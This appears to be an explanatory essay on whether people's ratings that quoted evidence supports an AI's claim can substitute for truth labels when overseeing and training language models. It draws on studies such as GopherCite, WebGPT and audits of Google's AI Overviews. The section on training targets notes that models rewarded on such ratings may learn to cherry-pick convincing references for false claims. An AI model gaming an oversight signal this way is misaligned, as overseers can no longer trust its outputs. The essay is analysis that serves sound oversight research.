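# Can human judgments that evidence supports a claim stand in for truth in oversight?

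## What a support rating is and why overseers use it

A support rating is a person's judgment of whether a piece of text, usually a short quotation, backs up a statement that an AI system has made. AI companies and researchers collect large numbers of these ratings to test and train language models (the programs behind chatbots). They mostly want to know whether the statement is true, but checking that is slow, so they ask the people they hire, known as raters, the easier question of whether the text supports it. The answer is a good substitute only to the extent that it matches what checking the statement's truth would show.

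### What it takes to check truth

Professional fact-checkers do much more than read a quotation. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, gather the relevant documents and see whether they fit the claim. For broader claims, fact-checkers often speak to experts, and then have to judge each expert's authority and how closely the expert's view matches the consensus in the field. They seldom rely on a single source, according to *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023). *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) describes how a professional would check a claim about purchases by cross-referencing the year, looking at how shops and online retailers count sales, and breaking the figures down by country. Amateurs do less, and a volunteer checking the same claim would use a search engine.

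Raters who judge AI output are closer to the volunteers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people from Prolific, a site for paid online tasks, check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, and their verdicts matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised that to 80.6%. An AI rater that the team built for the task, with a search tool, reached 87.7%. In a later round, more practised raters reached 82.7% on their own, but the pace in that round was only about 13 sentences an hour. So when an overseer asks ordinary raters about truth directly, each sentence takes minutes of research, and roughly one verdict in five is still wrong even after a majority vote.

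In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google timed full-time annotators on the easier question of whether a passage supported a chatbot's answer. The annotators took an average of 137 seconds at first and 73 seconds after practice. The practised annotators were about twice as fast as the Prolific raters, which is a smaller time saving than one might expect, though the comparison is loose because the annotators and the tasks differ. The saving also depends on the passage being short, since practised annotators still needed more than four minutes to check a summary against a whole news article.

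Reliability is probably a better argument for support ratings than speed. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *WebGPT*, which describes a system built at OpenAI that browsed the web and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. Comparing two of these answers took a rater around ten minutes, even without independent research. The researchers still preferred to ask about support, because an arbitrary claim can be technical, subjective or vague, and a rater may have no sound way to settle it. It is easier to judge whether a set of sources backs the claim, and easier to write an unambiguous procedure for doing so, which helps different raters agree more often.

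### The terms, with one example

Suppose someone asks a model when the New York subway opened. The model answers 1904 and shows a few lines from an article about the subway that give that year. Rashkin and colleagues used this example to train their annotators, and it is enough to explain most of the terms.

"The New York subway opened in 1904" is the claim, a statement that can be true or false. The lines on the screen are the evidence, and the article they come from is the source. Attribution means linking the claim to the source said to back it. A truth label is the best available verdict on whether the claim is correct. It might come from a reference answer, an expert or careful research.

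Entailment is the relation between two texts when anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. Researchers who study it sort pairs of texts under three labels:

- **Entailment.** The passage gives 1904 and the claim is "1904". Whoever believes the passage should believe the claim.
- **Neutral.** The claim is "late 1904". The passage neither confirms nor rules out "late".
- **Contradiction.** The claim is "1910". The passage and the claim cannot both be right.

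Most support ratings have only two values, so a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts gets the same "not supported" rating as one that the source contradicts. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject an answer that dated a subway's opening to "late 1904" because it went beyond the passage. They also told them to reject an answer that credited several basketball players with four awards each when the passage gave them three. The basketball answer contradicts its source, but the subway answer is true, since the first line opened on 27 October 1904. A "not supported" rating is therefore not evidence by itself that a claim is false, because the model may only have picked a poor quotation.

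Suppose raters see two replies to the subway question, each with a quotation, and pick the better one. After many thousands of such picks, researchers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a person would choose. The reward model gives any reply a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, without anyone checking when the subway opened.

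### GopherCite, step by step

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the clearest statement of the whole proposal. It describes GopherCite, a system built on Gopher, a large language model of the time.

The system passes the user's question to Google Search unchanged and fetches up to ten pages. The model then writes many candidate answers, each based on a single page. A candidate always consists of a short answer, the page's title, and a quotation. The software only lets the model quote text that appears word for word in the page, so it cannot invent a quotation.

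That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested four newer language models, without any such constraint, on the narrow task of drawing inferences from public records. Between 1% and 30% of the models' cited answers included a quotation that was not verbatim. Among the answers whose quotations were all genuine, only 49% to 73% were right. A model writes its answer and its quotation together, and nothing in the mechanism makes the answer follow from the quotation.

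Human raters for GopherCite judged whether quoted evidence supported a model's answer. They saw a question and two candidate answers, each with a quotation and the title of the page it came from. They marked each answer as plausible, supported, both or neither. "Plausible" meant that the answer would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported" meant that the evidence was enough to show the whole answer to be true. An answer could have either property without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the model replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, the model named the cathedral and quoted a line about its location and listed status. Raters marked this as plausible but not supported.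 Finally, they said which of the two candidates they preferred.

Menick and colleagues took all their training data from a pool of 113 raters who had agreed with the researchers' own verdicts at least 85% of the time in a trial. Raters were to do no outside research and use only what the screen showed, which did not include the page's web address. In the instructions, the researchers described the evidence as a genuine quotation from Wikipedia and told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

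The researchers then used the ratings in three stages of training. They first tuned the language model on about 5,000 answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported, mainly to teach it the format. Then they trained a reward model on some 33,000 rated pairs. They gave it the quotation but not the rest of the page, so that it had the same information as the raters. Finally, they used the reward model's scores in two ways. In reranking, the language model writes, say, 64 candidate answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model itself, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Raters then judged new answers, and the researchers repeated the process.

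Raters found the best answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on short factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for an explanation. The samples were small (115 and 121 questions), so the margin of error was six or seven points either way. Most of the gain came from the reward model. On the factual questions, the tuned model's first answer passed only 50% of the time, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers raised that to 80%. Human-written reference answers, shown with the paragraph annotators had chosen for them, passed 83.5% of the time.

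These figures are out of date, since the models of 2026 are far more capable, but the design is still used and the numbers are still commonly misread. The 80% is the share of answers approved by raters who saw one quotation and did no research, not the share that were correct. The researchers acknowledged this difference. On questions written to attract popular misconceptions, raters judged many of GopherCite's answers to be supported, but few were true.

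### Three questions that all go by the name of support

Teams that collect support ratings ask raters different questions, and what an overseer can learn about truth from a rating depends on how the question was worded.

Menick and colleagues asked whether the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They added that a rater who happened to know the answer to be false should mark it as not supported. Truth is thus part of the question, and the rater's own knowledge is part of the test. (The rule sits awkwardly with the instruction to treat Wikipedia as always correct. A rater who spots an error in Wikipedia has to break one of the two.)

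Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources. Let *s* be a sentence, *t* the time at which someone says it, and *P* the part of a source that the system cites. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*. The sentence has to make sense without the earlier conversation, so "It opened in 1904" must first be paraphrased as "The New York subway opened in 1904", with the same meaning. Annotators first saw the answer without the source and said whether they could understand it. If they could, they were then shown the source and told to ignore whether it was correct or trustworthy. Under this framework, judging factuality requires a separate measure of source quality.

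Nakano and colleagues used a third wording, which counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. So the rater had to judge whether the source was reliable, and common-knowledge claims could count as supported without a quotation.

These questions can have very different answers. Suppose a guidebook misprints the year the subway opened as 1914, and a model answers "1914" and quotes the guidebook accurately.

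| Answer and evidence | GopherCite's question | "According to *P*, *s*" | WebGPT's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1904", passage gives 1904 | passes | passes | passes |
| "Late 1904", passage gives 1904 | fails | fails | fails, unless the rater treats it as common knowledge |
| "1914", misprinted guidebook, rater knows the real date | fails | passes | fails if the rater marks the guidebook as unreliable |
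| "1914", misprinted guidebook, rater has no idea | passes | passes | passes if the guidebook looks reliable |

The answer "1914" is false, but it correctly passes the "according to" test because the guidebook does give that year. Under GopherCite's question, one rater rejects the answer and another accepts it because they know different things, though neither has made a mistake.

GopherCite's question is the better stand-in for truth when raters know the subject, as with subways, because it lets them object to a false claim. But overseers most need help with claims that raters know nothing about. The extra clause doesn't help there, because a rater who cannot recognise a false answer has only the quotation to go on, much like an annotator using the "according to" test. The GopherCite wording also makes ratings harder to interpret, because a high score may reflect good evidence or merely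 raters who did not know enough to object. The "according to" test seems safer because it measures only whether the source supports the claim and makes it clear that the other steps from source to truth are unmeasured.

### Four jobs for a stand-in

Whether a support rating is good enough depends on how the overseer uses it. The GopherCite project used ratings to estimate how well its system performed, to compare versions of the system with each other and with rival systems, to select individual answers for training, and, through a reward model, as the target of training. These uses are increasingly demanding if the ratings are to replace truth labels.

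**Estimating a system's accuracy** asks the least, because errors can cancel or an overseer can correct for them. Let *p* be the share of a system's claims that are true. Let *a* be the true approval rate, the share of true claims that raters mark as supported, and *b* the false approval rate, the same share among false claims. Then the share of all claims that raters mark as supported is

*r* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

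Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and raters approve 90% of the true claims (*a* = 0.9) and 40% of the false ones (*b* = 0.4). They approve 72 true claims and 8 false ones, so the approval rate *r* is 0.8, which equals the accuracy *p* only by coincidence. When *r* and *p* differ, an overseer who has measured *a* and *b* on a sample with truth labels can still recover the accuracy as *p* = (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), provided that *a* and *b* are not equal.

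In practice people often skip the correction and relabel the support rating as a measure of factual accuracy. The evaluation prompt in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) has a model count the claims in an answer that the retrieved documents support and convert the share into a "factuality score", with more than 90% supported scoring five out of five. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), all six questions under the heading "Factual Accuracy" concern how well the answer fits the evidence. Both papers use automatic judges where GopherCite used people, but they make the same substitution of support for truth, and readers can no longer tell this from the labels.

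**Ranking systems** is easier in one respect. If *a* and *b* are the same for two systems, and *a* is larger than *b*, the more accurate system gets the higher score, and the overseer doesn't need to know either rate. But if the rates differ between systems, errors that did no harm when the overseer looked at one system can reverse the ranking of two. For example, a second system might have only 70 true claims in 100 but find more persuasive quotations for its false ones, so that *b* rises to 0.7. Raters would then approve 63 true claims and 21 false ones, giving the less accurate system a score of 84, compared with 80 for the first.

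Rashkin and colleagues say that consistency among annotators matters most when the ratings are used to rank models. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since raters who all overrate fluent quotations will agree with each other and still rank the models wrongly. Changing the judge can also change the result. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small difference, as scored by an automatic judge, in how often two models added claims that were not supported by the material they were given. The difference disappeared when a stronger judge scored the same responses (−0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.08).

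**Labelling single answers** loses the protection of averages, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the first example above, the estimate was perfect, but raters rejected 8 true claims and approved 8 false ones, so 16 labels in 100 were wrong. That the errors cancel overall doesn't help a user who relies on one answer. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant for a government agency. An automatic judge compared the assistant's answers with how staff had resolved old support tickets, a firmer standard than a quotation. When a person audited 21 of the judge's verdicts, about 76% were sound. The developers explicitly chose to act on averages, and to change nothing because of a single verdict until a human had confirmed it.

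**Serving as a training target** is the most demanding of the four jobs. In the other three, the answers already exist when the raters see them, and *a* and *b* are facts about those answers, but training changes the answers. A false claim with a convincing quotation earns the same reward as a true one, so the model learns to write more claims like the 8 false ones that raters passed. The ratings would have to stay accurate on answers that nobody has seen yet and that the model will write because they score well, and no sample taken before training can establish that. Nakano and colleagues recognised this danger in their own method, which they thought gave models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even where those references did not fairly reflect the evidence.

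## How often an answer rated as supported is true

An overseer with a pile of approved claims wants to know what share of them is true. That depends on the share of all claims that are true (*p*), the true approval rate (*a*) and the false approval rate (*b*). Out of all claims, raters correctly approve a share *pa* and wrongly approve a share (1 − *p*)*b*, so

P(true given rated as supported) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

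Suppose that 70% of a model's claims are true, and that raters approve 85% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, they approve 595 of the 700 true ones and 90 of the 300 false ones. An approval therefore raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to about 87% (595 of 685). A rejection lowers it to about 33%, because 105 of the 315 rejected claims are true.

In this example, the false approval rate (*b*) matters more than the true approval rate (*a*). If the raters approved every true claim, the share of approved claims that are true would rise only from 87% to 89%. If they instead halved their false approval rate, from 30% to 15%, the share would rise to 93%. An approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *a*/*b*, which is about 2.8 here. When *a* and *b* are equal, an approval does not change these odds. Reducing *b* can raise the ratio much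 further than increasing *a*, because *a* cannot go above 1 while *b* can shrink towards zero.

The share of approved claims that are true also depends heavily on the questions. With the same raters, it would be 98% for a model that is right 95% of the time, but 55% on questions so hard that the model is right only 30% of the time. So an overseer can't measure this share on one set of questions and assume it holds on another, even if the raters behave identically on both.

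### How raters come to approve a false claim

If the evidence is true and strictly entails the claim, the claim is true. So when raters approve a false claim, either the evidence doesn't strictly entail it or the evidence is false, at least when read literally.

In the simplest case, the rater misreads. A rater who is skimming may not notice that the passage lists three awards for each basketball player while the answer lists four.

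A rater can also read a passage correctly and approve a false claim because the passage is wrong. The passage may come from a misprinted guidebook, or from text that nobody meant literally, such as a slogan or a novel. Outdated text is a common cause. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, to confirm that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model agreed and cited an article on PayPal's own website, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. *DREAM* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI-written research reports, includes a set of such cases that its researchers built by pairing true statements with plausible false ones. They gave every false statement a web page that agrees with it and passes the standard citation checks.

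Finally, the passage may be true and make the claim likely without entailing it, while other evidence outweighs it. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. Strictly, this is also a failure of entailment, but it differs from misreading because the rater has understood the passage correctly. Few passages strictly entail a claim, so raters routinely accept partial support, and they are usually right to. More careful reading would reduce misreadings but would do little about wrong sources or missing evidence, because raters can't detect either from what they are shown.

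### GopherCite on questions that invite mistakes

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. People judged the same answers in two ways. In one, raters judged whether each answer was plausible and supported, as usual. In the other, raters saw the answer without its quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. Using the lists as a guide, they marked whether the answer was truthful, meaning literally true about the real world.

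Raters marked 59.3% of the answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.4% as truthful. The researchers don't report how many answers received both marks. Even if raters approved every truthful answer as supported and plausible, 36.9% of all answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were approved but untruthful. So at most 38% of the approved answers were truthful. The real figure is probably lower, since 38% would require raters to have approved every truthful answer. The false approval rate, meaning the share of untruthful answers that raters approved, was at least 48%, because 77.6% of all answers were untruthful and at least 36.9% were both untruthful and approved.

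Raters marked some absurd answers as both plausible and supported. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about a fireman who does that.

One explanation Menick and colleagues offer is that the raters' training material didn't cover metaphor, satire or fiction. The raters' comments suggest that they approved claims they could see weren't true. This seems to conflict with GopherCite's rule that raters should reject what they know to be false, since they didn't need a source to know that a soft drink doesn't make wings grow.

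The researchers' other, more fundamental explanation is that a system required to quote something is at a disadvantage when the truth is too obvious for anyone to have written down. The search found no page stating that Red Bull cannot give people wings, so the system had nothing to quote for the true answer, but it could quote the slogan for the false one. When somebody had published a correction, the system did well. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the 10% myth, and raters found the answer both supported and true.

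The quotations did not make the system more accurate either. Plain Gopher, without quotations, gave truthful answers 31.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for GopherCite. But Gopher was also more often uninformative, and this benchmark counts non-committal answers as truthful. The two were about equal in the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21.2% for Gopher and 22.2% for GopherCite. GopherCite used a reward model to choose the best of 16 candidate answers, and this selection seems to have increased approval without making the answers more truthful.

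These numbers are close to a worst case. The benchmark's designers wrote the questions to trap models, which lowers the share of true answers and probably raises the false approval rate. On ordinary questions, the source more often states the true answer plainly. The 38% is therefore proof that ratings can fail badly, but not an estimate of how often they fail in normal use.

### Attributed QA and the trouble with exact match

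Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, measured both support and truth on questions that people had typed into Google. They built many systems that each answered a question and cited a Wikipedia paragraph. For support, they took the majority vote of five trained raters, who applied the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues on 1,000 questions. For truth, they used exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer word for word.

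Across the systems, the correlation between the support score and exact match with the reference answer was 0.45, so one score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The two scores can also rank systems in opposite orders. Among the main designs, the system with the best support score (65.5%) matched the reference answer 41.1% of the time. A system that produced both the answer and the Wikipedia address from memory matched it 50.1% of the time, but raters found only 46.0% of its answers supported.

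Part of the disagreement is the fault of exact match, though. When Bohnet and colleagues looked at answers that raters had approved and exact match had failed, they found several kinds of correct answer:

- **A different form of the same answer.** A system named Julie Kavner as the voice of Marge Simpson, while the reference answer was "Julie Deborah Kavner".
- **A reference that had gone out of date.** The reference gave 2016 as the last time that Clemson won the national college football championship, but the team had won again in 2018, as the system said.
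- **More than one good answer.** For where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, the reference listed England and the East India Company. The system answered China, which is where the company's tea had come from.

All these mistakes make true answers look false, so support probably tracks real correctness better than 0.45 suggests. Bohnet and colleagues had no more accurate truth label for these questions, so it is hard to say how much better.

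Another comparison in their results doesn't depend on the quality of the truth label. Two of their systems gave the same answers and differed only in the paragraph they cited. One cited its top search result, and the other cited the highest-ranked result that contained the answer. Raters found 51.0% of answers supported with the first method and 63.3% with the second. The answers were equally true in both cases, so the whole 12-point difference came from how well the systems chose their citations. An overseer who took the support score for accuracy would see an improvement of that size as real progress.

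### Experts who label both properties

Truth labels should be better when they come from people who know the subject. *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used 2,177 questions written by people with formal training and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields. Six systems, most of them built on GPT-4, answered the questions. The same experts then went through the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence. For each claim, they marked how completely the evidence supported it, rated the reliability of the source on a three-step scale, and rated the claim's correctness on a five-step scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect".

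The experts marked just over half of the claims as definitely correct, and in many fields they marked more than 85% as correct. Support was less consistent, with about 35% of the medical claims and 31% of the legal ones lacking complete support. Around 51% of the medical claims cited sources that the experts did not consider reliable. GPT-4 without a search tool did worst on citations. It named sensible websites, such as NASA's for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page's content was unrelated to the claim.

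This dataset is nearly ideal for measuring how well support tracks truth, but Malaviya and colleagues analyse each label separately, which gives neither *a* nor *b*. They released every label for every claim, so anyone could calculate both rates. The rates would need careful interpretation, because the same person gave both labels while viewing the evidence, and a convincing quotation could have raised both. Malaviya and colleagues also suspect that the experts were reluctant to choose "definitely correct" because it is hard to be sure of a fact in a short time.

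Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, reused the questions on newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but they did not fill the gap because they checked only whether the cited web addresses worked. About 8% of the 168,021 addresses did not work.

### Google's AI Overviews: usually right, often not fully supported

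Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have the opposite problem to GopherCite's. In 2026 Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, published a study of these overviews that The New York Times had requested. Oumi's software searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote with reference answers. A language model judged whether each overview gave the reference answer. Oumi's own support judge, a model that predicts whether evidence supports a claim, checked every sentence against the passages that the overview cited.

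When Gemini 3 generated the overviews, 91% gave the correct answer. Only 39% were both correct and fully supported, so 52% were correct without full support. The other 9% were wrong, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been fully supported. Fully supported overviews were therefore correct at least 81% of the time (39 out of 48), and the others at least 85% of the time (52 out of 61). So Oumi's published figures don't show that full support made an overview more likely to be right.

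Accuracy and support moved in opposite directions over time. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article on the study, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. Over the same months, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. Someone who tracked only support would have concluded that the product was getting worse.

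Much of the gap comes from a difference in scope. Correctness covered only the question Oumi asked, while support covered every claim in the overview, including unrequested details. The judge rated 67% of individual claims as supported. If claims were supported independently at that rate, an overview with two claims would be fully supported 45% of the time, and one with three claims 30% of the time. A result near 39% is about what one would expect, even if most of the unsupported claims were harmless extra details. Oumi had no truth labels for those details, so the study can't show how many were false.

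The support figure may also be too low. Oumi compared each overview with the text fragments that Google linked to, but Gemini may have drawn on the rest of the page or on sources that the overview didn't list. Oumi checked its judges by hand on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, the support judge made no wrong approvals and had a wrong-rejection rate of about 3%.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the test, which keeps around a quarter of the questions, are within about 3% of their scores on the original. This fairly answers the complaint about errors, but not the one about untypical questions. Accuracy and support could both be quite different on everyday searches.

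Two of the mistakes reported in the Miami Herald's article show what support ratings would and wouldn't catch. One overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's own list, which includes him. Any rater who looked at the list would reject this claim. Another overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the overview's links went to a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the verdict would depend on which line the rater saw.

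Other audits of the same product have found support rates ranging from 47% to about 89%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an earlier version of Oumi's judge on medical overviews and found support for only 47.1% of 12,175 directly cited statements. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims from a broader range of searches. Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't* (2026), which appears to report on the same audit, puts the share without support at one in nine. Medical questions may be harder, but the audits also followed different rules. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used more of the cited page than Oumi did, and did not count a claim as a failure if a reader could infer it from the page.

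### Two measurements on newer models

Two studies from October 2026 give enough counts to work out both approval rates, and the results are far apart.

In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) simulated the records of an online shop, including orders, reviews and customer enquiries. Ten language models, including GPT-5.4, each answered 1,680 questions by searching these records. An automatic judge compared the answers with reference answers drawn from the records, and it agreed almost perfectly with human graders on a sample of 2,500. A second automatic judge, which did not see the reference answers, checked whether the evidence the model had retrieved supported every claim in its answer.

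| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,057 | 148 |
| Incorrect | 4,145 | 5,450 |

Of the correct answers, 98% were rated as supported, as were 43% of the incorrect ones. Only 63% of the answers rated as supported were correct, compared with 43% of all answers. Rejections were much more informative than approvals, since fewer than 3% of the answers rated as unsupported were correct. In Oumi's data, by contrast, at least 85% of the overviews without full support were correct.

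The simulated records define what is true, so the 4,145 supported errors can't come from bad sources. Choi and colleagues found that the models failed mostly on questions that require several linked searches. For example, a question might ask for the average rating of whichever seller had presented a certain product. A model that identifies the wrong seller can still report that seller's rating accurately. The evidence then supports the number as that seller's rating, but not as the answer to the question. Mistakes of this kind are probably the main source of the supported errors, and a judge who only compares the answer with the retrieved records could easily miss them.

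Walters and colleagues found much better results. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as the club a footballer plays for, and checked whether the page that a model cited contradicted its answer. The page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for answers that gave the old value, but in only 6 of 694 citations for answers that gave the current value. If a rater approved every answer that the cited page did not contradict, *a* would be 99% and *b* would be 18%. This test is looser than support, because an answer would pass even if the page never mentioned the fact. Requiring support could only lower both *a* and *b*.

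The result was better because the wrong answers usually departed from a cited page that was right. Models often answered without opening any of the pages they had found, relying on the short extracts in the search results and on what they had learned in training. Support ratings are good at catching such errors, since a person who reads the cited page finds them at once. In the retail study, the models had mostly followed their evidence, but the evidence was about the wrong thing, and support ratings are poor at catching answers that follow a misleading source.

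This also means the false approval rate can differ between models on the same task. In another test, Walters and colleagues gave models a fact sheet with one outdated line to find. The cited page contradicted the answer in 16 of 17 failures by Google's Gemma 4 31B, run with reasoning switched on, but in none of 12 failures by GPT-5.6 Luna. Checking citations would therefore have exposed nearly all of Gemma's failures and none of Luna's. The counts are small, but they are a real example of unequal error rates, which can reverse a ranking by support.

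The true approval rate also depends on how much support the raters require. For *Search-G1* (2026), a project on training models to search, three annotators judged the evidence behind 180 answers already known to match the reference. Among those from a model that searched when prompted to, they rated 40% fully supported, 21% unsupported and the rest partly supported. So *a* is 40% if raters require full support and 79% if they accept partial support.

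The studies that allow a calculation line up as follows.

| Study | Share true (*p*) | True approval rate (*a*) | False approval rate (*b*) | Approved answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menick and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 22% | unknown | at least 48% | at most 38% |
| Choi and colleagues, retail records | 43% | 98% | 43% | 63% |
| Oumi, AI Overviews | 91% | 43% | unknown | at least 81% |
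| Walters and colleagues, changed facts | 95% | 99% | 18% | 99% |

Most of the spread in the last column comes from the share of answers that were true to begin with, so the column is not a ranking of the raters or judges. If the models in the retail study had been right 95% of the time, with the same approval rates, 98% of the answers rated as supported would have been correct, almost the same as for the changed facts. If only 43% of the answers about changed facts had been current, about 80% of those rated as supported would have been correct, instead of 99%. An approved answer is therefore most likely to be true when most answers are already right, and an overseer has the least need for approval in that case.

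### Truth labels have errors of their own

All these calculations treat the truth label as correct, but some truth labels actually record whether evidence supports a claim. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined VeriScore, a popular measure of factuality for long answers. VeriScore splits an answer into claims and checks each one against ten web search results, so a true claim that the results don't support gets the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues instead checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, models that wrote at length scored about 20 points lower for the same answers.

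Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right in 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Comparing support ratings with labels like VeriScore's would mostly show whether two searches had found similar pages.

Overseers cannot safely fall back on experts. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, knowing that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. On claims whose status the researchers had already established, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time. These were important, risky claims from complex reports. Simple facts should be easier to check, but an overseer would most want an expert's help with claims like these.

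Errors of that size could hide most of the difference in how often approved and rejected claims are true. In the worked example at the start of this section, 87% of approved claims and 33% of rejected claims were true, a gap of 54 points. Suppose the overseer measures this gap with experts who are right 60.8% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the ratings. The experts would label 58% of the approved claims and 46% of the rejected ones as true, and the gap would shrink to 12 points. If the experts instead saw the same quotations as the raters and were misled by the same ones, the ratings would look better than they are.

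## How people decide that a passage supports a claim, and why they disagree

To judge whether a passage supports a claim, a person has to decide what the claim means, fill in background knowledge that the passage leaves out, and decide how much inference to allow. People do this differently, so they disagree about a fair share of claims. Some of the disagreement is random and averages out over several raters, but some remains however many people rate the claim. On some other claims, nearly everyone makes the same mistake, so raters hardly disagree.

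### From the passage to the claim

Rashkin and colleagues illustrate the rater's work with an invented example about the musician George Harrison. The claim is that he was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968), but not his age, so the rater has to work it out. The rater also has to take "his album" to mean Harrison's own album, which most people would do without noticing.

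Their other example relies more on the rater's own knowledge and assumptions. The claim is that the full running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes. The passage gives 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of the first film, 179 for the second film and 201 for the third, which add up to 558. But the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and has to assume that the second and third figures are also for theatrical editions. A fan who knows about the longer extended editions might object that the "full" running time is well over 558 minutes, while someone who has never heard of them would see nothing wrong.

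Real annotators had the same difficulty with names. One answer credited Ann Veneman with an award, but the passage called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators rejected the answer because they couldn't be sure this was the same person. Another answer said John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the passage's sentence about who created it called him only "Mayer". The annotators accepted that answer, but two of the researchers, acting as experts, rejected it. The team eventually wrote rules for these cases, including when a surname is enough to identify someone.

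There is no agreed limit on how large an inference a rater should allow. In formal logic, a passage entails a claim only if the claim is true in every possible situation in which the passage is true. The 558-minute claim fails this test, because the passage would still be true if one of its figures were for an extended edition. Researchers who build datasets of entailment judgments have mostly used a looser test from 2006, which asks whether a typical reader would conclude that the claim is most likely true. The 558-minute claim probably passes this looser test. The "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues use doesn't specify how confident a rater must be. They told annotators to apply it strictly, but each annotator still had to decide what counted as strict.

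### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

Asking more people and taking the most common answer resolves disagreement well if there is one right answer and each rater sometimes misses it by accident. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreements about entailment come from such accidental errors. They took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was to be true. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

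If raters disagreed only because of noise, their ratings of a pair should form a single hump around the right answer. Two humps would mean that the raters had split into camps. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings, fitted a one-hump curve and a two-hump curve to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. A single hump was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of them the second hump held more than a fifth of the weight, and these splits generally showed up again in the set-aside ratings. The answer for one such pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and for another on whether something must have happened if a person confesses that it did.

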